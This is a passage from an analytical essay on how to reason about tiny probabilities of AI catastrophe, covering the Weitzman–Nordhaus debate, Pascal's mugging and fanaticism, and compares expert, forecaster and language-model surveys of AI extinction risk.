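Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. Wellbeing must fall towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of disasters must fall more slowly than their severity rises. Under the first assumption, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 10<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, but real societies accept tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive.

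To test the second assumption, Nordhaus measured falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He summarized them with a *tail exponent*, which is lower when the tail is fatter. If the exponent is 3, an outcome ten times as extreme is a thousand times less likely. In his simplified version of the theorem, the expected value of an extra unit becomes infinite only if risk aversion is at least one plus the exponent. The exponent was about 4.2 for all the disasters in his sample and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. Nordhaus also used Antarctic ice cores to put an upper limit of around 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and argued that such a limit means the theorem doesn't apply to climate change.

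Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not model any policy, and that an infinite expected loss is a reason to act only if some action would reduce it. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, for example, they should not affect how much we spend on stopping the others. The same reasoning applies directly to AI. Nordhaus did not dismiss tail events, and his list of candidates for careful attention includes "robotic enslavement".

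Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of these objections. He agreed that anyone can remove the infinity by capping the damage, trimming the distribution or changing the utility function. The result is then a very large finite number whose size depends on exactly how this is done, and there is little evidence on how to do it. Weitzman also noted that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in all his climate modelling.

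I find it hard to award the dispute to either side, and a later review split it too.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the published criticisms and judged that most of them fail once Weitzman's model is extended. Some economists, for example, had argued that even if the first extra unit sent to the future has infinite value, we should not send everything, because a guaranteed minimum makes further units much less valuable. Millner answered that no climate policy can guarantee such a minimum. Using the damage formula from Nordhaus's model and a published distribution for warming, he found that the expected loss remains infinite when η is above 1.5, unless the policy itself thins the tail. In his view, only the objection to the utility function holds. If ruin is extremely but finitely bad, the expected loss is no longer infinite and policy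 can become fairly insensitive to the tail. Somebody still has to decide how bad ruin is, which Millner regards as an ethical and empirical question.

An AI catastrophe can kill at most the 8.2 billion people now alive, so on a person-affecting view, at $10 million a life, the expected loss cannot exceed $82 quadrillion. On an impersonal view, the cap is much higher and far less certain. It is 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Bostrom's figure for the Earth alone, and vastly more if humanity settles space, as "Astronomical Waste" supposes.

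### A power law with a cap

A simple example shows how much a cap can matter. Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is x<sup>−a</sup>, where a is the tail exponent, and no loss can exceed some cap. The expected loss is then as follows.

| Tail exponent | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 21 | infinite |
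| 0.9 | 27 | 62 | infinite |

With an exponent of 1, losses between 10 and 100 are a tenth as common as losses between 1 and 10 but ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the expected loss, about 2.3. The six such ranges between 1 and a million add up to about 14, and the nine between 1 and a billion add up to about 21. With an exponent of 0.9, each range adds about a quarter more than the one before. With an exponent of 1.1, each adds about a fifth less, and the sum approaches a finite limit.

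Suppose a precaution costing 20 would prevent all these losses. With a cap of a million, it is worth buying only if the exponent is 0.9, but with a cap of a billion, it is also worth buying if the exponent is 1.0.

Data on ordinary losses are little help in choosing between the rows. In a record of 100 losses, about 8 should exceed 10 if the exponent is 1.1, and about 13 if it is 0.9, but chance can easily shift either count by three. Telling 1.1 from 1.0 with reasonable confidence takes about 400 losses. Nordhaus's estimates, from decades of economic history, had standard errors between 0.16 and 0.75. And with an exponent of 0.9 and a cap of a billion, about 90% of the expected loss comes from events larger than the largest in a typical record of 100, so an analyst has to assume that the same exponent holds for those events.

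### Pascal's mugging

If enormous stakes can outweigh any small probability, a swindler can exploit anyone who reasons this way. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version of this wager with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a huge number of people. The number is so large that writing it out in full would take far more material than the universe contains.

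Yudkowsky pointed out that a standard way of assigning probabilities, which favours hypotheses with short descriptions, lets the number of victims in such a threat grow much faster than its probability shrinks, because a short formula can name an unimaginably large number. He had no solution to this problem. A person would ignore the stranger, but Yudkowsky worried that every choice made by an AI that strictly followed the calculation might depend on minute differences between minute probabilities.

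Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with Pascal as the victim and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger claims magical powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for it. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one, and he hands over the wallet. Greater scepticism would have protected him only until the mugger raised the offer.

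Critics of work on existential risk say that this work makes the same kind of offer as the mugger. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates the resemblance with a dialogue in which the mugger doesn't rely on magic. He tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague, and that a brewery which also makes vaccines can finish the cure if someone buys one more pint to help pay its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes the combined chance one in a quadrillion. With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. The mugger lowers the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still very good value for £2.

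The mugger then points out that any trip to the shops might end in a collision with an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty, so Pascal should choose his route accordingly. Pascal replies that an equally silly story supports the other route and that the two cancel. (Ord and colleagues relied on such cancelling in their example of the dropped pencil.) But the mugger's argument works unless the two stories cancel exactly. With 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, a difference in risk of one in 10<sup>15</sup> between the routes is worth ten lives, and nobody can estimate the danger of a shopping trip to fifteen decimal places. At that level, even a person willing to follow the expected-value rule can't use it to choose a route.

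### Is AI safety a mugging?

Serious arguments about AI involve probabilities far higher than one in a quadrillion. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, complains that people who put a risk at 1 in 1,000 sometimes describe working on it as falling for Pascal's wager. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still plan for it before every takeoff, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. The chance of a planet-killing asteroid is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers are watching for one. Lewis suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place when the probability is one in a million or more, and leaves open what to do at, say, 10<sup>−60</sup>.

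This seems right about the size of the number. But airlines and fire insurers have long records to work from, while someone who gives an AI project a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. That is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but it is a different objection from calling the argument a Pascal's mugging.

Others answer the charge by saying that p(doom) is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this misses the point, because the charge concerns the risk reduction rather than the baseline risk. In Thornley's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The baseline risk of hell is 50%, but the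 offer is still a mugging, because handing over your wallet is absurdly unlikely to make any difference.

Thornley nevertheless thinks the charge fails. He argues that the situation is still open and that any reader is at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI laboratory. This is a weak estimate of influence, since billions of other people are about equally close and most of them will change nothing. His claim that one has to argue for the risk reduction directly is stronger. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added that people who try to avert doom may also cause it, and Thornley agreed.

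It also matters who is deciding. One reader on LessWrong said that the appeal to a high p(doom) usually comes up in debates about what governments should do, where it is a better answer because few people doubt that a government could lower a high risk substantially. Another pointed out that small contributions add up. Suppose 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each person lowers it by one in a million, which saves 8,200 lives in expectation. It would be odd to call each of them a victim of Pascal's mugging when the group has a 1% chance of saving everyone.

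### Reckless or timid

Perhaps Pascal should have abandoned expected value when the numbers became absurd, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of doing so has unwelcome consequences. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, and you die that night.

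Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. A theory can handle this in three ways. On a *reckless* theory, every trade is an improvement, so it is worth giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. On a *timid* theory, some trade is not an improvement, so it can be right to forgo an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

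Recklessness is nearly the same as *fanaticism*, the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain, moderate one. Russell (2021) also states a version for disasters in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, on which for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Beckstead and Thomas suspect that timidity is especially hard to defend in such cases, since further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. But recklessness also has serious problems. A reckless theory prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, which brings back Pascal's original wager.

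Some philosophers accept fanaticism anyway. Harris, in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates the choice with a £1,500 donation. One charity would spend it on malaria nets and probably save a life. Another hopes to simulate human brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible but would be worth an enormous amount. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, grants that preferring the second kind of option seems fanatical but argues that refusing to is worse. Anyone who refuses must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Finally, their rankings must depend on remote events that the choice cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

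### Bounded value

The Egyptian problem is easiest to see in the most popular alternative to fanaticism, which puts an upper limit on value. Suppose the badness of losing N lives is N / (1 + N/10 billion), which rises towards 10 billion but never reaches it. If the mugger's threat has a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, it then counts for less than a millionth of a life, however many people he threatens.

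The limit also weakens the case for protecting the far future. Losing the 8.2 billion people now alive counts as losing 4.5 billion, and losing 10<sup>16</sup> future people counts as losing just under 10 billion. Including future people therefore roughly doubles the loss, whereas without the limit it multiplies the loss by more than a million. A precaution whose case depends on the size of the future may no longer be worthwhile, though any that is worthwhile for present people alone remains so.

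But if 10 billion people have already died in some distant galaxy, losing another billion here counts for only about a quarter as much as it otherwise would. Whether to fund a precaution on Earth could then depend on how many people died in that galaxy or suffered in ancient Egypt. Counting only the effects of one's own act avoids this, but then the total badness of a series of disasters depends on how one divides it into acts. The limit of 10 billion is also arbitrary. Like Weitzman's floor under consumption, it removes the infinity but makes the answer depend on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

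### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The other main alternative is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a refined version of this proposal, which they attribute to the philosophers Smith and Monton. It lets us dismiss Pascal's muggers immediately, and it matches how people behave, since nobody plans everyday activities around such unlikely events.

But a threshold creates a jump of its own. Suppose we treat any probability below one in a million as zero, and a measure would save all 8.2 billion people with a probability of 1.01 in a million. Its expected benefit is about 8,300 lives. If a new study lowers the probability to 0.99 in a million, the benefit drops to zero, whereas ordinary expected value would fall by only 2%. Near the threshold, the decision depends entirely on a tiny difference in probability, even though the rule was meant to stop tiny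 probabilities from controlling decisions. A gradual discount would smooth out the jump, but somebody would still have to choose where it starts and how steep it is.

The result also depends on how one groups the outcomes. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is five in a million, divided equally among ten scenarios such as an engineered virus or the seizure of nuclear weapons. The total is above the threshold, but if each scenario is assessed separately, its probability is only 0.5 in a million and all ten are ignored. In Lewis's everyday example, crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury that he roughly estimates at 8 in a million. With a threshold of one in 100,000, it would never be worth looking, yet someone who crossed once a day without looking for seventy years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of serious injury. Similarly, with a threshold slightly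 above one in a million, each of the 10,000 people working on AI safety should stay at home, even though together they would have reduced the risk by the full percentage point.

Defenders of a threshold can reply that it should apply to whole policies, or to what a group does together. That handles the road and the 10,000 workers, but it also brings back much of what some people hoped the threshold would exclude. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine the case for prioritizing the far future. This is plausible for AI, because most published estimates of the baseline risk are far above any proposed threshold. A threshold could still exclude a project whose effect on the risk is tiny.

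### The second probability

All these responses take the size of the future for granted. Thorstad objected to Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives because humanity would have to survive millions more centuries for those people to exist. A more general version of his argument shows that a high risk can make prevention less valuable than it looks.

Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. A measure that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by f × r. The expected gain is therefore

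f × r × (v/r) = f × v.

The risk r cancels out. If r is 20%, removing a tenth of it adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and the future is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If r is 1%, removing a tenth of it adds a tenth of a percentage point, but the future is worth a hundred centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century.

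With a billion people alive at a time, a tenth of a century's value is about 100 million full lives. Someone who assumed the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives were certain would value a one-percentage-point cut in the risk at 10<sup>14</sup> lives, a million times as many. The formula also implies that if the risk is constant and the whole future counts, removing a tenth of the risk has the same value whatever the baseline p(doom). By contrast, if only people now alive count, removing a tenth of a 20% risk saves twenty times as many lives as removing a tenth of a 1% risk.

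The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. On this view, humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a *time of perils*, in which it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives, space settlement, better institutions or safe advanced AI could make later centuries much less dangerous. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in 10,000 in every later one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then adds 0.02 × 10,000, or 200, centuries to humanity's expected future.

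The risk has to fall steeply and soon. If the 20% risk lasts for another twenty centuries before it drops, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving them, and the gain shrinks from 200 centuries to 2.4. Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect such a fall. Settling other planets, for instance, protects against asteroids better than against a hostile AI that could follow people there.

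But even someone who gives the early, steep fall in risk only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should put the expected gain at about 2.1 centuries, twenty times the constant-risk figure. The optimistic scenario accounts for most of the expected gain unless its probability is below about 1 in 2,000. Since 1 in 2,000 is well above Lewis's one in a million, a critic cannot dismiss the scenario as a mugging and has to argue about how likely a safe future is.

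## What forecasters and experts say, and how far apart they are

A survey estimate of AI risk is of little use in these calculations unless the reader knows who gave it, for what event and by what date. In the same three weeks, one panel of experts gave median probabilities of 0.08% and 62% for two different events. The 0.08% is for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow. The 62% is for an event by 2050 in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

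### The 2026 expert panel

The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than a tenth of everyone alive dying within five years, which is about 820 million people today. A war that killed everyone in the United States and Russia would fall well short of that threshold. Such a catastrophe would still be far from extinction, and humanity could recover from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also classes a disaster on roughly this scale as catastrophic, not existential.

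The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause such a catastrophe. The middle column comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| By | If AI progress is slow | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | not given | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference in risk between the two as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

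The overall figures are about what someone would give if they thought the rapid scenario had a one in four chance and otherwise expected the slow one. This is only a rough guide, because medians across a panel need not combine this neatly. Someone who thinks rapid progress is more likely than that should give figures closer to those in the right-hand column, even if they agree with the panel about everything else.

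AI has advanced a good deal since the panel answered. In September 2026 OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues that such results do not show that AI can keep improving itself without human direction. He expects major improvements in AI to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future, and if he is right, the left-hand columns are the relevant ones.

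The panel's optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as many as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules.

Experts and superforecasters think a smaller AI disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, is more likely than not by 2050. Experts put the probability at 62% and superforecasters at 70%, while the public put it at 35%. Most forecasters thought the disaster would come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

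A much lower threshold for catastrophe also explains why another survey from the same summer seems to contradict LEAP. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The highest figure in the chart Scribner printed from this study is 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, which is about seventy times LEAP's overall 0.3% by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, these experts defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a big enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

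LEAP's smaller event is a fairer comparison. LEAP's experts thought that if the event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it happens by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 16%, which is close to the MIT figures, so the two groups of experts may hardly disagree.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts of extinction itself are older. From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters gave probabilities and tried to change one another's minds, though few succeeded. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. These are the figures used to test the $100 billion programme.

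The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters'. It was 36 times as high for extinction by 2050 and 200 times as high for extinction by 2030, although both 2030 figures were tiny (0.02% for experts and 0.0001% for superforecasters). In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave the 50-death event a higher probability than the experts did, so the superforecasters' low extinction figures don't necessarily mean they think AI is harmless.

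The 2022 tournament also included LEAP's question about the death of a tenth of humanity. The tournament's AI experts gave 5% by 2050, and LEAP's experts gave 2% overall four years later. These were different people, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also note that about 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspects that the experts who agreed to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas.

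Medians also don't show how much the members of each group disagreed. The blogger titotal plotted the individual answers on a logarithmic scale, which separates 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, whereas an ordinary chart would show both near zero. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, which is the ratio of 10% to one in a trillion. Most of the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two were far lower.

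The range remains wide even without outliers. With zeros and the most extreme 5% of answers at each end removed, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates together still ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

None of this affects a median. If 99 people have a median estimate of 0.38%, the 49 above it could all switch to 90%, or the 49 below it to zero, and the median would not change. A confidence interval around the median can mislead in the same way, because it describes how precisely the sample locates the middle opinion in each group rather than how precisely anyone knows the risk. For extinction from all causes, the upper bounds of the tournament's intervals were only about two to five times the lower bounds.

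### Is nuclear war any better?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest together on nuclear war. One might expect more agreement about nuclear weapons, since they have existed since 1945 and specialists have studied their effects for decades.

A ratio is more useful for comparing an estimate with a break-even probability, and by ratio the difference nearly vanishes. For extinction by nuclear war by 2100, the medians were 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, a factor of 7.4. For AI the factor is 7.9. (titotal, working from the raw data, gets 3% for the nuclear specialists, which would make the nuclear gap much the larger of the two. There were only 14 of these specialists, so one or two answers can move their median a long way.)

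Within the groups, people seem to disagree widely about the risk of extinction whatever the cause, and somewhat more about AI than about nuclear war. The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear extinction cluster loosely around 1 in 1,000, apart from one person's estimate of one in a trillion, and their estimates for AI are more scattered. The nuclear specialists, however, disagreed slightly more about nuclear war than about AI.

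The estimates also depend on the deadline. In 2022 the median superforecaster thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it by 2100. This is consistent with a belief that the danger from AI depends on systems that did not yet exist.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease. They may have noticed something that makes all three more dangerous, such as weak international institutions. Part of each estimate may also reflect temperament, in which case asking the same people about more risks would provide little independent evidence.

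### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys poll professional AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline, and the median answer was 5%.

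Headlines about the survey of researchers led by Katja Grace were all variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey question was broader than extinction, and the researchers were estimating something close to existential catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace accepts that nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent stands for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

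Other researchers, chosen at random, got slightly different wordings. When the question added "within the next 100 years", the median was again 5%. When it specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI might destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But a change of wording doubled the median when it should not have raised it at all, so the difference between 5% and 10% is not reliable.

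Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that a committed minority produced the result. But the matching medians also suggest that having studied the subject made little difference to people's answers.

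The median estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe has been at least 5% in every published round of the AI Impacts survey since 2016. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that, in a newer survey on policy, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two results are compatible, since a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough reason to want slower development.

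The answers to this survey were also skewed. The mean answer to the main question was 16.2%, over three times the median, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction. A reader who thought every respondent equally likely to be right should act on the 16.2%, because expected loss depends on the mean. Few people would want to trust all the respondents equally, but using the median also involves a choice about weights, since the median is the same whether a respondent answers 6% or 70%.

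Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. Organizers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked the audience nearly the same question before the talks began, and the median answer was in the range from 40% to 60% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The audience had chosen to attend, and the question differed slightly in specifying that AI development would go unimpeded. People who work on existential risk fall in between. At one summit for them, cited by titotal, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for human extinction by 2100.

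| People asked | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | 2% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
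| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 40–60% |

### What language models answer

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers' question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. (Kauk averaged five runs of each model, which narrows the spread a little.)

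This is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 more experts would be, because the models learned from overlapping text, which probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. This pattern is harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. Newer models did not give higher figures than older ones, though their figures varied less. Price is a crude measure of ability, and developers also train their expensive models differently, so the link with price is weak evidence that better-informed systems give higher estimates.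 Kauk suggests testing for repetition directly by training models without the published estimates and checking whether they still produce the 10% figure.

Models give lower figures when the task is more like forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has a group of leading models search the web and produce new probabilities every week. According to Harford, their probability of AI killing around a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These figures are compatible with the 10%, which had no deadline and included disempowerment. They are also close to what LEAP's experts said, but the models can read LEAP's reports, so the two sets of figures may not be independent.

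### Public figures, and people who won't give a number

Newspapers more often quote individuals, whose estimates cover almost the whole scale. Scribner lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%. Shendruk adds the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at over 80%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, listed only as above zero. At the other end, the philosopher David Thorstad once gave 0.00002%, or one in five million, for AI by 2070 when a survey form required a number. titotal points out that this estimate would not place him among the most sceptical tenth of the tournament's superforecasters.

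Some of these numbers are hard to defend on any view of AI. An estimate of 99.99% leaves humanity a one in 10,000 chance of surviving. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that at least one in 1,000 medical papers should be retracted, and arguments about superintelligence are surely no more reliable than medical papers.

Forecasts also change meaning as people repeat them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute cites him as giving a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Civilization can go badly wrong without everyone dying, so that 25% and the tournament's 3% may refer to different events.

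Lists of this kind leave out many sceptics, because people who think the risk is negligible often refuse to name a figure. Klainerman says it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, and gives no probability himself. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun says any estimate is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". titotal observes that people who believe in the risk seem more willing to quantify it, and knows of no survey aimed at sceptics. The average published estimate is therefore probably higher than the average belief among everyone informed about AI, though nobody can say by how much.

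There is a serious argument for refusing to give a probability. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects that the public hears "10%" from a senior researcher as an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, say forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. If they are right, pooling the hunches does not help, and Shendruk describes it as turning a lot of baseless numbers into one.

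AI Impacts replies that every policy relies on a guess about the future, even if nobody states it. A government that decides to leave AI alone has guessed that the danger is small, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than an official's unstated one. The surveys have also refuted the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and this holds whether or not the researchers' beliefs are accurate.

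A survey can establish the range of informed opinion and which proposals would look worthwhile across most of that range. It cannot supply a frequency like the ones insurers use, because humanity has only one future to observe. Forecasters earn trust when about three quarters of the events they call 75% likely happen. Checking one-in-a-million forecasts the same way would require roughly a million of them.

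## Experiments and track records: how far the estimates can be trusted

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but researchers can test the people who make such forecasts. If a trivial change in the question changes someone's answer a lot, the answer deserves little trust. People who claim they can forecast decades ahead should also have done reasonably well on questions whose answers are now known.

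### Percentages and odds

College graduates' estimate of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the Forecasting Research Institute replaced percentages with "1-in-X" and gave examples of rare events. Their estimate of extinction from any cause fell even more. The 912 graduates in the original survey gave a median of 5% by 2100. In the follow-up, people from the same sample gave a median of 1 in 15 million when shown examples ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million).

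That is lower by a factor of 750,000. For AI, the two answers fall on opposite sides of the $100 billion programme's break-even probability, so a government relying on public opinion could get either decision by choosing the form of the question.

The format and the examples changed at the same time. Percentages may prompt answers between 1 and 99 because people mostly see them in contexts like election forecasts, whereas they associate long odds with lotteries. But a list of examples that goes down to 1 in 10 million could lower answers in any format. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group only common events, such as rolling a five, in the 1-in-X format.

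An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. Another reader replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both groups would put extinction from AI at roughly 1 in 300,000, and neither should buy the $100 billion programme. An effect that large seems unlikely among people who have thought about the question for years, but the institute had not tested the odds format on the tournament's participants.

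Even identically worded questions can produce very different medians. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several online surveys about the chance of extinction within 50 years. Two samples of over 200 people each answered the same question, but the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) in the other. A likely explanation is that many people choose practically zero, many choose 1% or more, and few choose anything in between, so the median jumps depending on which group is slightly larger. The answers of 395 Americans in 2018 fit this pattern, with 34% typing exactly zero for the next 50 years and only 5% typing a number between zero and 1%.

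The means in Greenberg's surveys were much steadier, between 11% and 18%. They were steady because in every survey between 11% and 18% of people put the chance of extinction at 50% or more, and those people's answers account for most of the mean. Expected-value calculations use the mean, so a government that acted on them would in effect be acting on the opinions of this minority.

### Months of argument

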